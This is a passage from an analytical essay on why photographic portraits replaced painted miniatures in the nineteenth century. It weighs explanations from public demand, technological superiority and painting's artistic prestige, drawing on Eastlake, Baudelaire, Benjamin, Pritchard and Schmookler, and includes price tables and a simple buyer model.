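Unlike The Spectator's critic of 1846, Eastlake thought photographs were less unflattering to older sitters than to young ones. Both critics expected many sitters to look worse in photographs than in life. Customers bought the portraits anyway, so they must have cared more about accuracy, speed or price than about flattery, but the sales do not show which.

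### Customers who did not care about art

Eastlake gave the classic statement of the third premise. She wrote that portraits belong to a class of facts wanted by people who "know and care nothing about their value as works of art", and grouped them with photographs of the moon, geological records and Prince Albert's prize ox. Hand-made portraits had been too inaccurate, slow and expensive to satisfy these people, and the painters who complained about photographers "could not even supply the demand".

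This was compatible with a low opinion of photographs as pictures. Eastlake called most photographic portraits "facial maps". A map is useful because its measurements are right, and relatives could supply the beauty and expression from memory, so they could treasure a portrait that a critic thought worthless. She also described photography as a new form of communication that was not a letter, a message or a picture.

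London's photography trade evidently grew before critics approved of it, which supports the explanation from public demand. The city had at least 147 photographers by 1857, when a prominent critic wrote that a photographic portrait no longer reminded her of a work of art at all.

Eastlake's account of what customers thought is less reliable. She cited no customers, and the conclusion suited her purpose. *The critical contribution of Elisabeth Eastlake (1809-1893) to the debate on photography* notes that her essay reassured conservative, educated readers about photography. If people who bought photographs had never cared about art, losing them as customers did art no harm. She was also too optimistic about the best miniaturists. She had heard that their studios were "less thronged of late" and expected their sitters to return, but miniatures were scarce at the Royal Academy by 1870.

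Some customers plainly did care how a portrait looked. They paid extra for hand-coloured photographs on ivory, which resembled miniatures. Eastlake regarded such pictures as more than enough for "the mere portrait want", but someone who wanted only a facial map would not have paid for the ivory. The third premise is therefore most likely to hold for the shilling portrait. Customers who bought expensive portraits liked them to look like paintings, even if they may not have needed critics to call photography art.

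### Status or separation

Freund's explanation is that people wanted portraits for social status. Raymond Williams (1974), a Welsh critic and historian of culture, gave a different explanation in *The Technology and the Society*. He described the photograph as partly "a popular extension of the portrait", useful for recognising people and keeping a record of them. But he thought it became much more necessary as people moved to the cities or emigrated, because separated families could use photographs to stay connected over distance and time.

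If Freund is right, portraits should have sold best to people who had recently made money, and these buyers should have displayed them where visitors would see them. If Williams is right, portraits should have sold well to servants, soldiers and emigrants, who would have wanted pictures small enough to carry or post. The Marseille prices fit Freund's account better. Eastlake's examples mostly fit Williams's, since she mentions photographs in Highland cottages, in a convict's cell and on a soldier's breast on the battlefield.

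Different customers could have had different motives. Separation was an old reason to buy a portrait, and well-off families had long ordered miniatures for that purpose. By the 1850s, many more families were living apart and even a housemaid could afford a picture. The first premise can be true on either account, but the two accounts give different reasons for thinking that the desire for portraits was growing before 1839.

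### The people who wanted to make photographs

Freund used demand to explain why people invented new techniques, as well as why photography became popular. She wrote that the middle class's need to glorify itself "provoked the development of new forms and techniques of portraiture". The historian Geoffrey Batchen found little support for this explanation of invention in what photography's inventors wrote.

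In *Each Wild Idea*, Batchen (2002) listed 21 people who recorded a wish to make photographs before 1839, or later claimed to have had that wish before then. They came from England, France, the United States, Brazil, Germany, Switzerland and Spain. The earliest are Henry Brougham and Elizabeth Fulhame, both in England in 1794. Six of the 21 cases date from before 1810 and ten from the 1830s, although the fame of Daguerre and Talbot may have influenced some of the later claims. Batchen found only isolated hints of the idea before the 1790s.

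These experimenters mostly wanted to record landscapes, natural objects and the image in the camera obscura. Eugène Hubert, a French architect, tried to photograph plaster sculptures. James Wattles, a student in Indiana, made a temporary image of an old stone fort behind the school garden, and Hercules Florence photographed the view from a window in Brazil. After making images of leaves and lace, Talbot photographed one window at Lacock Abbey, his family's house, at least six times. The inventors wrote about portraits only occasionally, and late.

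Batchen gives a cultural explanation for the timing. Around 1800, European writers and artists were becoming less sure that an observer simply receives a picture of the world, and more interested in capturing a passing moment as one person saw it. William Gilpin, who wrote about picturesque scenery, said in 1791 that he would give any price to "fix" the reflections gliding across his tinted viewing mirror. John Constable painted the same patch of sky repeatedly, noting the hour and the wind. Batchen accepts that middle-class demand for portraits helped make photography possible, but thinks it explains little about when the idea appeared.

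This evidence calls for caution because Niépce, according to Eastlake, needed seven to twelve hours to photograph a scene. He would have had little reason to write about portraits even if he had hoped to sell them one day. Still, the documents suggest that the wish to make a photograph and the desire for cheap portraits arose among different people for different reasons. Public demand is much easier to defend as an explanation for why photography spread than for why anyone invented it.

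Brian Winston, a media historian and former television producer, proposed a theory that covers both. He summarised it in stages in *How Does Technological Development And Adoption Occur In The Media?* (Winston, 2006). Technologists use existing science to imagine a device, then build prototypes, some of which work well. Prototypes mostly go unused until a "supervening social necessity" turns one into what people later call the invention. Society then absorbs the device slowly enough to protect existing businesses and institutions.

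Winston distinguishes three kinds of supervening necessity:

- **Another technology creates the need.** Railways needed instant signalling, and the telegraph succeeded after inventors had offered several workable versions to governments that did not want them.
- **Companies need something new to sell.** This produced the compact disc, but also Polaroid's instant home movies, which failed.
- **Society changes in some broader way.** The modern business corporation appeared in the 1870s and needed offices, which in turn needed telephones and typewriters.

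Winston's 1996 book *Technologies of Seeing* applies the theory to photography. Thomas Wedgwood and Humphry Davy made pictures in about 1802 but could not stop them from darkening, so in the theory's terms these would be a "partial" prototype, one that does not work properly. Freund's rising middle class would be a necessity of the third kind. Winston admits that this kind is the most contentious, because it is hard to trace how a broad social change causes people to adopt a particular machine.

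Williams was more doubtful that a need leads to the technology that would meet it. Some needs are beyond the science of the day. More often, he argued, the outcome depends on whose need it is, because a need attracts money and official support when it matches decision-makers' priorities. The French state's purchase of the daguerreotype is an example. In Eastlake's account of the debates of 1839, Arago told the deputies that one man with a camera could copy the hieroglyphs of Thebes and Memphis, which would otherwise take legions of draughtsmen scores of years. The peers heard that the camera could record a battlefield. Deputies had archaeology, science and national prestige in mind when they voted for the pensions, and customers who wanted pictures of their children benefited later.

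### Whether the argument is circular

Nobody in 1830 recorded what people would pay for a kind of picture that did not yet exist. A historian might therefore infer a latent demand for photographs from the sales of the 1850s, and then use that demand to explain the same sales. This argument would be circular, and it could be used to explain any product's success or failure by the presence or absence of latent demand.

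Winston's theory is open to this objection. He explains that Polaroid's instant movies failed because videotape already met the need. That is plausible, but if they had succeeded, he could have explained that just as plausibly. Anthony Smith made a related complaint in *A fantastic journey into the ether*, a review of Winston's history of media technology. He wrote that the theory seems to make the computer inevitable, which puts "an eerie kind of technological Calvinism" at the heart of the history of science.

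To avoid circular reasoning, we need evidence of public demand other than sales of photographs. There is a fair amount, because people were buying miniatures, silhouettes and physionotrace profiles long before photographs were sold.

The end of the English patents is another, imperfect test of this explanation. If people were already willing to pay for portraits and patents were keeping photographers out of the trade, new studios should have found customers quickly once the restrictions ended. The number of studios in the London directory rose from seven in 1852 to 66 in 1855, which Eastlake attributed to the expiry of the patent and the influence of the Photographic Society. It then more than doubled in two years. But the unpatented wet collodion process had arrived in 1851, and the historian Michael Pritchard has found that technical changes released latent demand. Customers may have been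 waiting for a cheaper process as much as for more studios. Their quick response still suggests that the demand already existed, since tastes rarely change so much in five years, although a new fashion could also explain it.

This evidence only partly answers the objection. It shows that people wanted likenesses before 1839, but not how many people. Nobody could have predicted from the order books of Marseille's miniaturists that photographers would soon sell at least 240 times as many portraits. The only evidence of demand on that scale is the sales themselves.

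### Why photography did not succeed earlier

People had wanted likenesses for centuries, so this constant demand cannot explain why photography succeeded in the 1840s rather than the 1740s. Most of photography's ingredients were also old. The camera obscura had long been available, as McCouat notes in *why wasn't photography invented earlier?*, and Johann Schulze published experiments with light-sensitive chemicals in the 1720s. Helmut Gernsheim, quoted by Batchen, called the delay "the greatest mystery" in photography's history.

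One possible reply is that demand for portraits grew. Freund's middle class was expanding from about 1750, and in Williams's account industrial society separated more and more families. But this growth does not explain the timing of photography especially well. The critic Walter Benjamin dated the move to quicker and cheaper portraits to around 1780, sixty years before photography. If middle-class demand was enough to produce a portrait machine, it had already produced the physionotrace, and something else must explain why photography took another half-century.

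A better reply is to concede that technology explains the timing of photography's success. Whether demand or technology is the better explanation depends on what is being compared. Between 1830 and 1850, the public's wish for likenesses probably changed less than the price and quality of what was on sale, so the new technology better explains why a shopkeeper had a portrait in 1850 and not in 1830. But photographers in 1850 could use the same cameras to photograph faces or churches, so the greater demand for portraits better explains why so many of them opened portrait studios.

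On this account, public demand can explain which uses of photography grew fastest and why a cheap process found so many customers, but explaining the timing also requires the technology. Freund would probably have rejected this compromise, because she thought demand had driven the technology as well.

### The carte de visite craze

The demand explanation also assumes that customers already wanted what photographers later sold them. The carte de visite, Disdéri's card-sized portrait, is the best reason to doubt this. Celebrity cartes were hugely popular with the middle classes in the 1860s and 1870s, and Lamb (2019) studied more than a thousand of them from London studios in *The Commodification of the Celebrity Portrait*.

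Lamb's collection shows how far the trade had moved from family likenesses. It includes the royal family, Prince Albert on his deathbed, the tightrope walker Blondin, the poisoner Dr Pritchard and John Bunyan's chair. One card from about 1863 is titled "Five Hundred Portraits". Another, from about 1872, shows the jury in the case of the Tichborne claimant, a man who said he was the missing heir to a baronetcy. That picture could not have met a latent demand from 1839. Lamb found that studios changed what they sold as collectors' ideas about celebrity changed, as businesses do when looking for new products.

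The format also encouraged people to buy more. An album with fifty slots and thirty portraits gave its owner a reason to buy another twenty. A friend who received someone's carte might feel obliged to have a portrait made at a studio to give in return. Demand could grow this way even if the photographer never advertised.

The demand explanation also doesn't easily account for the delay before the craze. Disdéri's patent made small card portraits cheaper in 1854, but they did not become a craze until around 1860. If customers had only been waiting for a low price, they should have responded sooner. A fashion, perhaps helped by the royal portraits that Mayall's studio sold from about 1860, explains the delay better.

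Sellers sometimes develop a product before the public demands it. Williams's own example is radio, where manufacturers developed broadcasting equipment before anyone had settled what to broadcast. The physionotrace operators also pursued customers by advertising, attacking their rivals in the newspapers and selling kits to amateurs. Even the sales before 1839 therefore reflect what people wanted after sellers had tried to persuade them.

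But sellers have limited power over demand. Winston regards companies' need for new markets as the least certain kind of necessity, because customers so often reject new products, as they did Polaroid's movies. Celebrity cartes also built on an older habit of buying portraits of famous people, which printmakers had sold as engravings and lithographs long before 1839.

The dates are a stronger defence. London's directory already listed 147 photographers in 1857, and servants were buying portraits for a shilling about three years before the craze began, so celebrity cartes and albums were not what persuaded those customers. The craze better explains why people kept buying photographs than why they bought their first one, since a family that already had a portrait of everyone in the house could still buy a photograph of the Tichborne jury.

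## The explanation from technological superiority

According to the superiority explanation, the main change after 1839 was in what people could buy. A servant could buy a shilling portrait in 1857 only because photographers had found a way to make one at that price. But a photograph was better than a miniature in some respects and worse in others.

### Miniature and photograph compared

The table compares a miniature with a daguerreotype of about 1845 and a paper print from a collodion negative of about 1860. The prices are British.

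| | Miniature | Daguerreotype, about 1845 | Collodion print, about 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A few guineas in the provinces, thirty or more in fashionable London | 12s 6d at a Brighton studio | About a shilling |
| Posing | Several sittings | About half a minute | A few seconds in good light |
| Accuracy | Varied with the painter | Very fine detail, often reversed left to right | Fine detail, the right way round |
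| Colour | Full colour | None without hand-colouring | None without hand-colouring |
| Size | From locket size to 6 inches high or more | Usually about 3 inches high | About 3½ inches high for a carte de visite |
| Copies | The artist had to paint another | The photographer had to rephotograph the plate | Any number from one negative |
| Durability | Colours could fade and ivory could crack | Stable under glass, but a touch could ruin it | Often faded |

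The photograph's clearest advantage was speed, although a studio visit took longer than the exposure and might not produce a good portrait. Spartacus Educational's *The History of Photography in Brighton* describes Prince Albert's visits to William Constable, who ran the town's first studio. On 5 March 1842 the Prince could not get a good picture. He returned two days later and posed for eight, some of which were also poor. Two short visits were still less trouble than the several long sittings needed for a painted portrait.

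The Spectator's critic thought in 1846 that even the most accomplished painter could not match the daguerreotype's detail with months of work. But a detailed picture could still be a poor likeness. Many daguerreotypes showed a mirror image of the sitter, which mattered because the two sides of a face differ. Of the two leading London studios, Claudet's portraits were the right way round and Beard's were sharper.

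Miniaturists kept an advantage in colour, which every miniature had. In November 1853 Robert Farmer, a Brighton shopkeeper who sold daguerreotypes, charged 1s 6d for a plain portrait and 2s 6d for a coloured one, so he must have expected some customers to pay two-thirds more for colour.

In the United States, ivory miniatures generally started at $8, according to Incollect's *Images of the American People*, but other small hand-made portraits cost $1 to $4. A daguerreotype of the most common size, 2¾ by 3¼ inches, cost about $2 in the 1840s and 1850s, according to Google Arts & Culture. That was a quarter of the starting price of an ivory miniature, but no cheaper than many other hand-made portraits. Customers who switched from a painter to a daguerreotypist who charged the same must have done so for accuracy, speed or novelty.

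Prices then fell, and by the early 1850s a customer could pay 25 cents for a plate 1⅝ inches long, or 50 cents for a low-quality portrait from a "picture factory", according to American Daguerreotypes' *The Social Construction of the American Daguerreotype Portrait*.

Large photographs were expensive. The Boston studio Southworth & Hawes charged at least $15 for a plate of 6½ by 8½ inches. According to the photography blog Art Blart, that would buy a working-class family's coal for a year. For the same $15, a self-taught "folk" painter would make an oil portrait of about 30 by 25 inches, more than thirteen times the area. Smaller plates also needed shorter exposures, which gave daguerreotypists another reason to keep their pictures small.

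The Metropolitan Museum of Art notes that American miniaturists had been painting larger, more strongly coloured pictures with a high finish and sharp focus. This prepared them badly to compete with photographers, because the camera was best at sharp detail.

Photographs were easier to copy than miniatures, but the advantage was small until paper prints replaced the daguerreotype. Even so, the family of the American politician John C. Calhoun had several copies made of Mathew Brady's daguerreotype of him. Daguerreotypists also advertised copies of painted miniatures, according to The Magazine Antiques.

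Neither painted miniatures nor photographs were reliably permanent. Watercolour fades in strong light, and thin ivory warps. A daguerreotype lasts well behind sealed glass, but a fingertip can wipe the image off a bare plate. Photographs on paper had the worst reputation, and in 1855 the Photographic Society in London appointed a committee to find out why so many were fading.

Photography also improved the paintings it competed with. The Spectator's critic thought that painted portraits were already more lifelike and better shaded because painters had learned from photographs. In an 1857 passage quoted by Fine Books & Collections, Harper's Weekly wrote that the portrait painter's vocation was "not gone but modified", and that portrait painting by the old methods was defunct.

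### The argument from timing

People had wanted likenesses for centuries before the new technology appeared. If each technical improvement removed an obstacle to buying and sales rose soon afterward, the improvement probably caused much of the rise.

The first portrait studios fit this argument well. In 1839 few sitters could keep still for the several minutes a daguerreotype needed. Alexander Wolcott and John Johnson opened a studio in New York in March 1840, with a camera that used a curved mirror instead of a lens to shorten the exposure. Early in 1841 John Frederick Goddard, a chemist and science lecturer in London, treated plates with bromine as well as iodine, which cut exposures to less than a minute, or to seconds in bright sun. Richard Beard opened England's first portrait studio in Regent Street on 23 March, and by early November his licensees had opened others in Plymouth, Bristol,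 Cheltenham, Liverpool, Nottingham and Brighton.

Two days after the Brighton studio opened, a correspondent in the Brighton Guardian welcomed a way of getting a correct likeness "without the tedium of sitting for hours to an artist". The remark is useful because it was made at the time, rather than in a later attempt to explain the studio's success. The correspondent presents accuracy and saved time as the attractions and does not mention the price, which was a guinea. The praise may have been a favour to an advertiser, since Constable's notice appeared on the same page.

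Faster plates made studios possible but did not guarantee customers. According to Spartacus Educational, the Liverpool studio took 500 portraits within two months of opening, while Alfred Barber's studio in Nottingham took only 53 in four months. Liverpool had five or six times as many people, and its studio opened in September, before the worst of the winter light, but its monthly rate was nearly nineteen times Nottingham's. Barber presumably used much the same equipment, so most of the remaining difference must have come from the local customers or how he ran the business.

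Another problem with the argument is that technical improvements could result from the prospect of sales as well as cause sales. Beard, a coal merchant who speculated in patents, employed Goddard to speed up the plates because he wanted to sell portraits. Without the expected demand, Goddard might not have found a faster plate in 1841.

### Pritchard's three periods

In *The development and growth of British photographic manufacturing and retailing 1839-1914*, Pritchard (2010) looked at the relationship between technical change and demand. The thesis is a history of the firms that made and sold cameras, plates and chemicals. Few of these firms left archives, so Pritchard relied mainly on the photographic press, especially the British Journal of Photography and the Photographic News. He also used trade catalogues, patents, company registrations, censuses and the London Post Office directories.

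According to the directories, London had fewer than twenty portrait studios until 1853, twelve years after Beard opened the first, but nearly 180 by 1859. Pritchard attributes the growth mainly to wet collodion, the glass-negative process of 1851. Photographers took about two years to adopt it widely, because it needed improving and they were unsure whether they had to pay to use it.

Collodion also attracted some amateurs, but they were few. The Photographic Society, the leading one in the country, had about 360 members in mid-1854, including professionals and people living overseas. Pritchard estimates that Britain probably had fewer than a thousand amateur photographers at any one time up to the mid-1850s. The number of people practising photography fell in the 1860s, when the chemistry had stopped improving much and collodion was still awkward to use.

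Gelatin dry plates reversed this decline in the 1870s. Portrait studios gained little from the early plates, and most switched only when the plates became more sensitive towards the end of the decade. Amateurs benefited much more because they no longer had to prepare their own.

In the 1890s celluloid roll film brought in a third group, whom Pritchard calls snapshotters. They wanted pictures of their families and holidays but had no interest in chemistry. Kodak's lawyers claimed in 1915 that nine-tenths of amateurs knew nothing about photography and did not want to. Roll film made little difference to studios and serious amateurs until the twentieth century, but Pritchard considers it crucial for snapshotters.

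Pritchard concludes that each of these technical changes released a latent demand. By contrast, no mass demand developed for scientific instruments, and that trade remained small and made little use of machinery, even though some instrument makers were among the first to make cameras.

The latent demand in Pritchard's conclusion differs somewhat from the public's demand for portraits. In the 1850s the main buyers of photographic equipment were studio owners, who needed it to serve paying sitters, so the growth in studios is indirect evidence of what sitters wanted. The new buyers of the 1870s and 1890s wanted to take pictures themselves, which is different from wanting a portrait, such as one of a son who is emigrating.

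Collodion's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of the daguerreotype patent expiring in August 1853. Some of Brighton's new studios sold daguerreotypes that autumn. Constable had cut his price to 12s 6d by the end of 1843. In November 1853 William Lane was charging 2s and Farmer was charging 1s 6d. Farmer's price was 88 per cent lower than Constable's had been ten years before. Lane's and Farmer's pictures may have been smaller or worse, but they used the same basic process as Constable's.

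The daguerreotype was the dominant form of photography in the United States for twenty years, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Daguerreian Era and Early American Photography on Paper, 1839–60*. American daguerreotypists were selling portraits for 25 and 50 cents in the early 1850s, so a cheap mass market did not depend on collodion. The term "picture factory" suggests that some of them saved money by dividing the work among several people, which improved how they made portraits but not the camera or the chemistry.

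The evidence is better for dry plates and roll film, because each had its largest effect on the people it helped most. Higher incomes alone do not easily explain why the number of photographers fell in the 1860s, when the country was getting richer, and recovered after dry plates arrived. Pritchard does say that incomes and leisure time played a large part in the later growth. The numbers are also uncertain. He says it is impossible to determine how many snapshotters there were before 1914, and the evidence for the fall in the 1860s comes more from press reports than from counts.

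### Demand-pull and technology-push

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether demand or technology drives innovation in general. Demand-pull is the view that inventors and firms work on whatever they expect to sell. Technology-push is the view that discoveries come first and lead to new products, which then find or create a market.

Jacob Schmookler, an American economist, made the best-known case for demand-pull, most fully in his 1966 book *Invention and Economic Growth*. In *Economic Sources of Inventive Activity* (1962), he had already argued that new goods rarely appear without an existing demand, "albeit possibly only latent". He thought technology tends to lag behind what people want. He also compared patents with activity in the building industry. If inventions drive an industry's growth, patents should usually rise before the industry does, but patents led building activity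 on only four of twelve occasions.

Schmookler's larger project covered American patents from 1836 to 1957. *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (Schmookler, 1962), a progress report on the project, dealt with railways, farming, papermaking and oil refining. He later compared up to 23 industries and found that those investing the most in equipment also had the most patents for equipment they could use.

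Scherer (1982) explains and retests these results in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*. In Schmookler's data, differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in patents between industries, and an industry with twice the investment had about twice the patents. When Schmookler instead grouped patents by the industry that produced them, differences in that industry's sales accounted for only about 43 per cent of the variation. He thought this was because firms in fields such as chemicals and electronics had more scientific knowledge to draw on, and so made more inventions for the same sales.

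Scherer used patents issued to 443 American corporations in 1976 and 1977, and covered 245 industries, compared with Schmookler's 23. Investment accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in patents for equipment. For patents on industrial materials, the measures of demand accounted for only 15 to 20 per cent. These results are weaker than Schmookler's but still support demand-pull. They do not settle whether demand or invention came first, since an industry may also invest because someone has invented a machine worth buying.

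In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed several studies that had presented demand as the dominant influence on innovation, and judged many of their findings invalid. Most of the studies defined demand so broadly that it included other kinds of influence, which makes it easy to find demand behind any successful product. The studies also examined different things, so their results could not be combined into one conclusion.

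Another criticism, especially relevant to photography, is that some of the studies looked at how products spread rather than how they were invented, according to AcaWiki's *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, a summary of the article. Demand could easily matter more for a product's spread than for its invention. Mowery and Rosenberg still thought that demand was necessary, but not sufficient.

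Economists still disagree about whether demand or technology drives innovation. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) found the evidence inconclusive. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2021) studied patents and trade among 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012, and found support for technology-push but not for demand-pull. Industries grew faster when the industries whose inventions they built on patented more. But Hötte warns that patents are a poor measure of how a technology spreads, which is the main question about photography.

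Vivien Walsh's 1984 study of the chemical industry, one of the earlier studies that Hötte reviews, may be a better guide. Walsh found that breakthroughs created new markets, and that demand in those markets then led to smaller improvements. Photography seems to have developed similarly. Its inventors wrote little about portraits before 1839, but once Daguerre's process was public, the prospect of selling portraits encouraged people such as Beard to pay for faster plates.

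### A model with three buyers

Technology and demand can both affect a sale, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. A miniature costs 100 and a photograph 20. A buyer's gain from a picture is what it is worth to that buyer minus its price. Buyers choose the picture with the larger gain, and buy nothing if neither is worth its price.

| Buyer | Value of miniature | Gain from miniature | Value of photograph | Gain from photograph | Choice |
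|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 40 | 20 | Miniature |
| B | 110 | 10 | 60 | 40 | Photograph |
| C | 30 | −70 | 25 | 5 | Photograph |

Before photography, A and B would each have bought a miniature and C would have bought nothing. Now A still buys a miniature, B buys a photograph instead (substitution), and C, a new customer, also buys a photograph (market expansion). The miniaturist has lost half the trade, although all three buyers value a miniature more highly than a photograph. Photographers can therefore take customers from miniaturists without making better pictures, if their pictures are cheap enough.

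With these values, B switches when the price of a photograph falls below 50, and C starts buying below 25. A would keep the miniature even if photographs were free, because a free photograph would give A a gain of only 40. If the price falls gradually, the miniaturist loses B before C starts buying. That could have happened in Britain, where the guinea portraits of 1841 were too expensive for most people but not for many of the miniaturists' customers. But with different values, new buyers could appear first.

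The miniaturist could win B back by charging less than 70. Two sales at 69 would bring in 138, compared with 100 from selling only to A. But if each miniature takes work worth 50 to the painter, two sales at 69 leave a profit of 38, while one sale at 100 leaves 50. The painter does better by keeping the high price and losing B. This might help explain how a few miniaturists could keep charging high prices while the trade as a whole declined.

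If the value A places on a photograph rises from 40 to 130, A gains 110 from buying one and switches too. A better lens or a skilled colourist could cause this rise, which would support the superiority explanation. A change in taste could also cause it, for example if all A's friends began collecting cartes de visite. Changes in price are easier to interpret, because historians can often find out what photographers charged without guessing what customers felt.

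### Superior for what purpose?

A common objection is that "superior" means nothing until we say what the picture is for. The model supports this objection, because the same buyer can want pictures for different purposes. Suppose A also wants to send portraits to ten relatives abroad, and each portrait is worth 30 to A whether a painter or a photographer makes it. The ten portraits are worth 300 to A, but ten miniatures would cost 1,000 and ten photographs 200. A would therefore send photographs to the relatives and still buy a miniature for the drawing room.

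A product is superior for every purpose only if it is at least as good in all respects and costs no more. Photographs never met that test against good miniatures, mainly because they lacked colour. They came closer against the bad, cheap portraits that The Spectator's critic called caricatures, which took longer to make than photographs and cost about as much. The superiority explanation is therefore most convincing at the cheap end of the portrait trade, though painters there also left the fewest records.

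Anyone judging which technology was better may choose the purpose to judge it by after seeing what sold. In 1899 the journalist H. M. Tindall, whom Orams and Simkin quote, wrote that people had once "preferred the novelty of an exact portrait to a 'work of art'", but now realised that a miniature and a coloured photograph were quite distinct. In 1918 the reviewer in *Modern Miniatures* wrote that the miniature had "served the same purpose as the photograph". The reviewer's account would mean that photographers did the miniaturists' job better or more cheaply, while Tindall's would mean that many customers had stopped wanting what miniaturists offered. Both were writing long after the miniature's decline, and Tindall was promoting its revival, so neither remark is strong evidence of what buyers wanted in the 1840s.

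Exposure times and prices are better evidence of technological superiority, because historians can measure them separately from sales. A sitter in 1841 wanted a correct likeness without long sittings, so "superior" meant faster at producing one, and a daguerreotypist could do it in less than a minute.

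## The explanation from painting's artistic standing

Price and speed cannot explain why anyone kept buying oil portraits. By the early 1900s the American painter John Singer Sargent charged about 1,000 guineas for a full-length portrait in London, two and a half times Lawrence's price in 1810, while a photographer would take a sharp likeness of the same sitter for a few shillings. According to the explanation from artistic standing, Sargent's customers wanted a work of art, which a photographer could not sell them.

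Writers who hold this view often run together three claims:

- Photography succeeded although critics did not consider it art.
- Painting's prestige protected it from photography.
- Photography pushed painters away from realism.

A historian can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. The claims about prestige and realism are even in tension, because painters who kept their customers through prestige had little commercial reason to change how they painted.

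### Success without recognition

Photographers took up the daguerreotype without waiting for critics to accept it as art. Conway Morris (2016), in *How Photography Cast New Light on Art*, a review of a Tate Britain exhibition, puts plate sales in Paris alone at half a million within a decade of Daguerre's announcement. According to Aubenas (2016), a curator at the French national library, the daguerreotype was the only early process to have immediate commercial success, while photography on paper flourished quietly as an art form. The more artistic process therefore sold less, though this may be because buyers preferred sharper pictures.

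The critics' main objection was that no artist's hand had made the picture. *Trompe l'oeil* (Pinson, 2002) traces this argument in the French-language press. Rodolphe Töpffer, a Swiss artist and critic, made it most fully in 1841. He distinguished the "identity" of a photograph, which merely duplicates an object, from the "resemblance" of a painting, which expresses an idea of the object through the painter's handling and style. He thought that even a perfect photograph in full colour would reach only the eye, while a painting reached the spirit.

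Other critics were delighted. Jules Janin wrote in the magazine *L'Artiste* in 1839 that the greatest masters had never produced such a drawing. Opinion was still divided decades later, according to *Musing on Medium*, a study of landscapes made around Yosemite in the 1860s and 1870s. It is more accurate to say that photography succeeded amid disagreement among critics than despite their united opposition.

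### What Baudelaire feared

In 1859 the French photographic society exhibited in the same building as the Salon, the official art exhibition in Paris, but with a separate entrance. The poet Charles Baudelaire's review of the Salon for the *Revue française* included a chapter called "The modern public and photography". According to *Baudelaire et la photographie*, it was the only text he wrote on photography, apart perhaps from one poem.

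Baudelaire thought the public believed that art is the exact reproduction of nature. Anyone who believed this would conclude that a machine that reproduced nature exactly was the perfect artist. He argued that photography strengthened the belief by satisfying it, and that painters then tried to please the same public by painting what they saw instead of what they dreamed.

He was willing to let photographers record crumbling ruins and decaying manuscripts, and help naturalists and astronomers. He thought photography should serve the arts and sciences as shorthand serves literature. But if it took over any of art's functions, he wrote, it would soon "supplant or corrupt" art altogether, helped by the stupidity of the multitude.

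He worried more about taste than trade, and said little about portraitists losing commissions. He called photography the refuge of failed painters. He also took its popularity for granted, which is good evidence that photographers could prosper without the approval of critics like him.

Baudelaire is a less reliable source on what photographers' customers thought. Eastlake had written two years earlier that people who wanted facts did not care about art, whereas Baudelaire believed they had mistaken facts for art. Neither asked any customers. If either was right, a photographer could sell portraits without a good review.

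Baudelaire's behaviour shows that someone could want photographs and still deny that they were art. He was a friend of the Paris photographer Nadar and sat for him several times. In 1865 he asked his mother for a photograph of herself that would be exact but have the softness of a drawing. Grøtta's *Photography Clichés* discusses his 1859 attack on photography alongside his lasting interest in the new media of his day.

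### Benjamin's contrary claim

In *Paris, the Capital of the Nineteenth Century*, a 1935 synopsis of a planned book, Walter Benjamin blamed photography for the extinction of the miniaturist's profession. He thought the reasons were artistic as well as economic, because "the early photograph was artistically superior to the miniature portrait." He gave a technical reason for this superiority, that long exposures required intense concentration from the sitter, and a social one, that the first photographers and most of their clients belonged to the avant-garde.

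Menick takes this to mean that photographers and their clients considered the photograph superior, and objects that Benjamin offers no evidence for this. Menick also finds the reasoning circular, since it amounts to saying that people made and bought photographs because they thought photographs were better.

The charge of circularity is weaker than it looks, because Benjamin was judging the pictures himself, for a reason that did not depend on anyone's opinion in the 1840s. The lack of evidence is a bigger problem. Even if the early photographs were better art, Benjamin needed to show that buyers noticed and left the miniaturists for that reason.

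Benjamin's 1931 essay "Little History of Photography", reprinted in his *Selected Writings* (1999), contains slightly more evidence. Benjamin quotes the artist Emil Orlik, who thought that holding still for so long gave early sitters an expression like those in well-painted pictures. He also quotes the photographer Karl Dauthendey, who recalled that people hardly dared look for long at the first portraits because the tiny faces seemed to look back. However, Orlik was writing long afterwards, and Dauthendey's viewers were reacting to the portraits' clarity rather than to their artistic quality.

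Benjamin's 1931 essay also fits badly with the synopsis. He credited the quality of early photographs to the miniaturists' training as craftsmen rather than to their artistic background. He also described the typical client as a member of a rising class, and a prosperous merchant in 1845 was not usually avant-garde.

The explanation also fits the dates poorly. By about 1842 exposures had fallen to well under a minute, so the sitter's long concentration could have improved portraits only in the first few years of the trade, but the miniature continued to decline until at least 1870. Nadar, whom Benjamin singles out, took up photography in the mid-1850s, when a portrait needed only seconds. Many of the leading writers and painters of Paris, including Baudelaire, sat for him, but they were a tiny share of the people buying portraits.

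### Prestige or a different use

Not everyone at the time thought prestige was protecting painters. Henri Le Secq, a painter and photographer, said in 1863 that photography had harmed painting considerably and "killed portraiture especially". Rooseboom found that hardly any figures survive for portrait painters' earnings, so nobody can check this claim directly. The careers of painters like Sargent show that Le Secq was wrong about the most successful portrait painters, though he may have been right about the least successful.

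The miniature is the best test of whether prestige could protect a kind of painting from photography. Miniatures may have ranked below large oils, but they had far more artistic standing than a shilling photograph. Sir William Ross was a knighted Royal Academician, and critics still praised his miniatures in the 1850s. The trade collapsed anyway once people could carry or post a photograph instead.

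In the 1840s and 1850s, a daguerreotype three inches high could not replace a large oil portrait over a fireplace or at the end of a town hall, and it had no colour. Size and colour may therefore be enough to explain why oil portraits survived in those decades, even if painting's prestige played no part.

The two explanations predict different outcomes once photographers can supply large pictures in colour. A customer will then choose the painting only if its prestige and anything else the photographer cannot copy are worth more than the difference in price.

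Photographers were making enlargements by the 1860s, and colourists painted over them. The Lumière brothers began selling colour photographic plates in 1907. Yet universities, companies and royal families have kept commissioning oil portraits, although a large colour print now costs a tiny fraction of the price. Size and colour no longer explain these purchases, so the buyers must value the painter's name, the handmade surface or the expense itself.

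For such buyers, a painting's prestige is hard to separate from its use. A college that commissions a portrait of its retiring head wants to honour the person, and a cheap picture would not do that as well.

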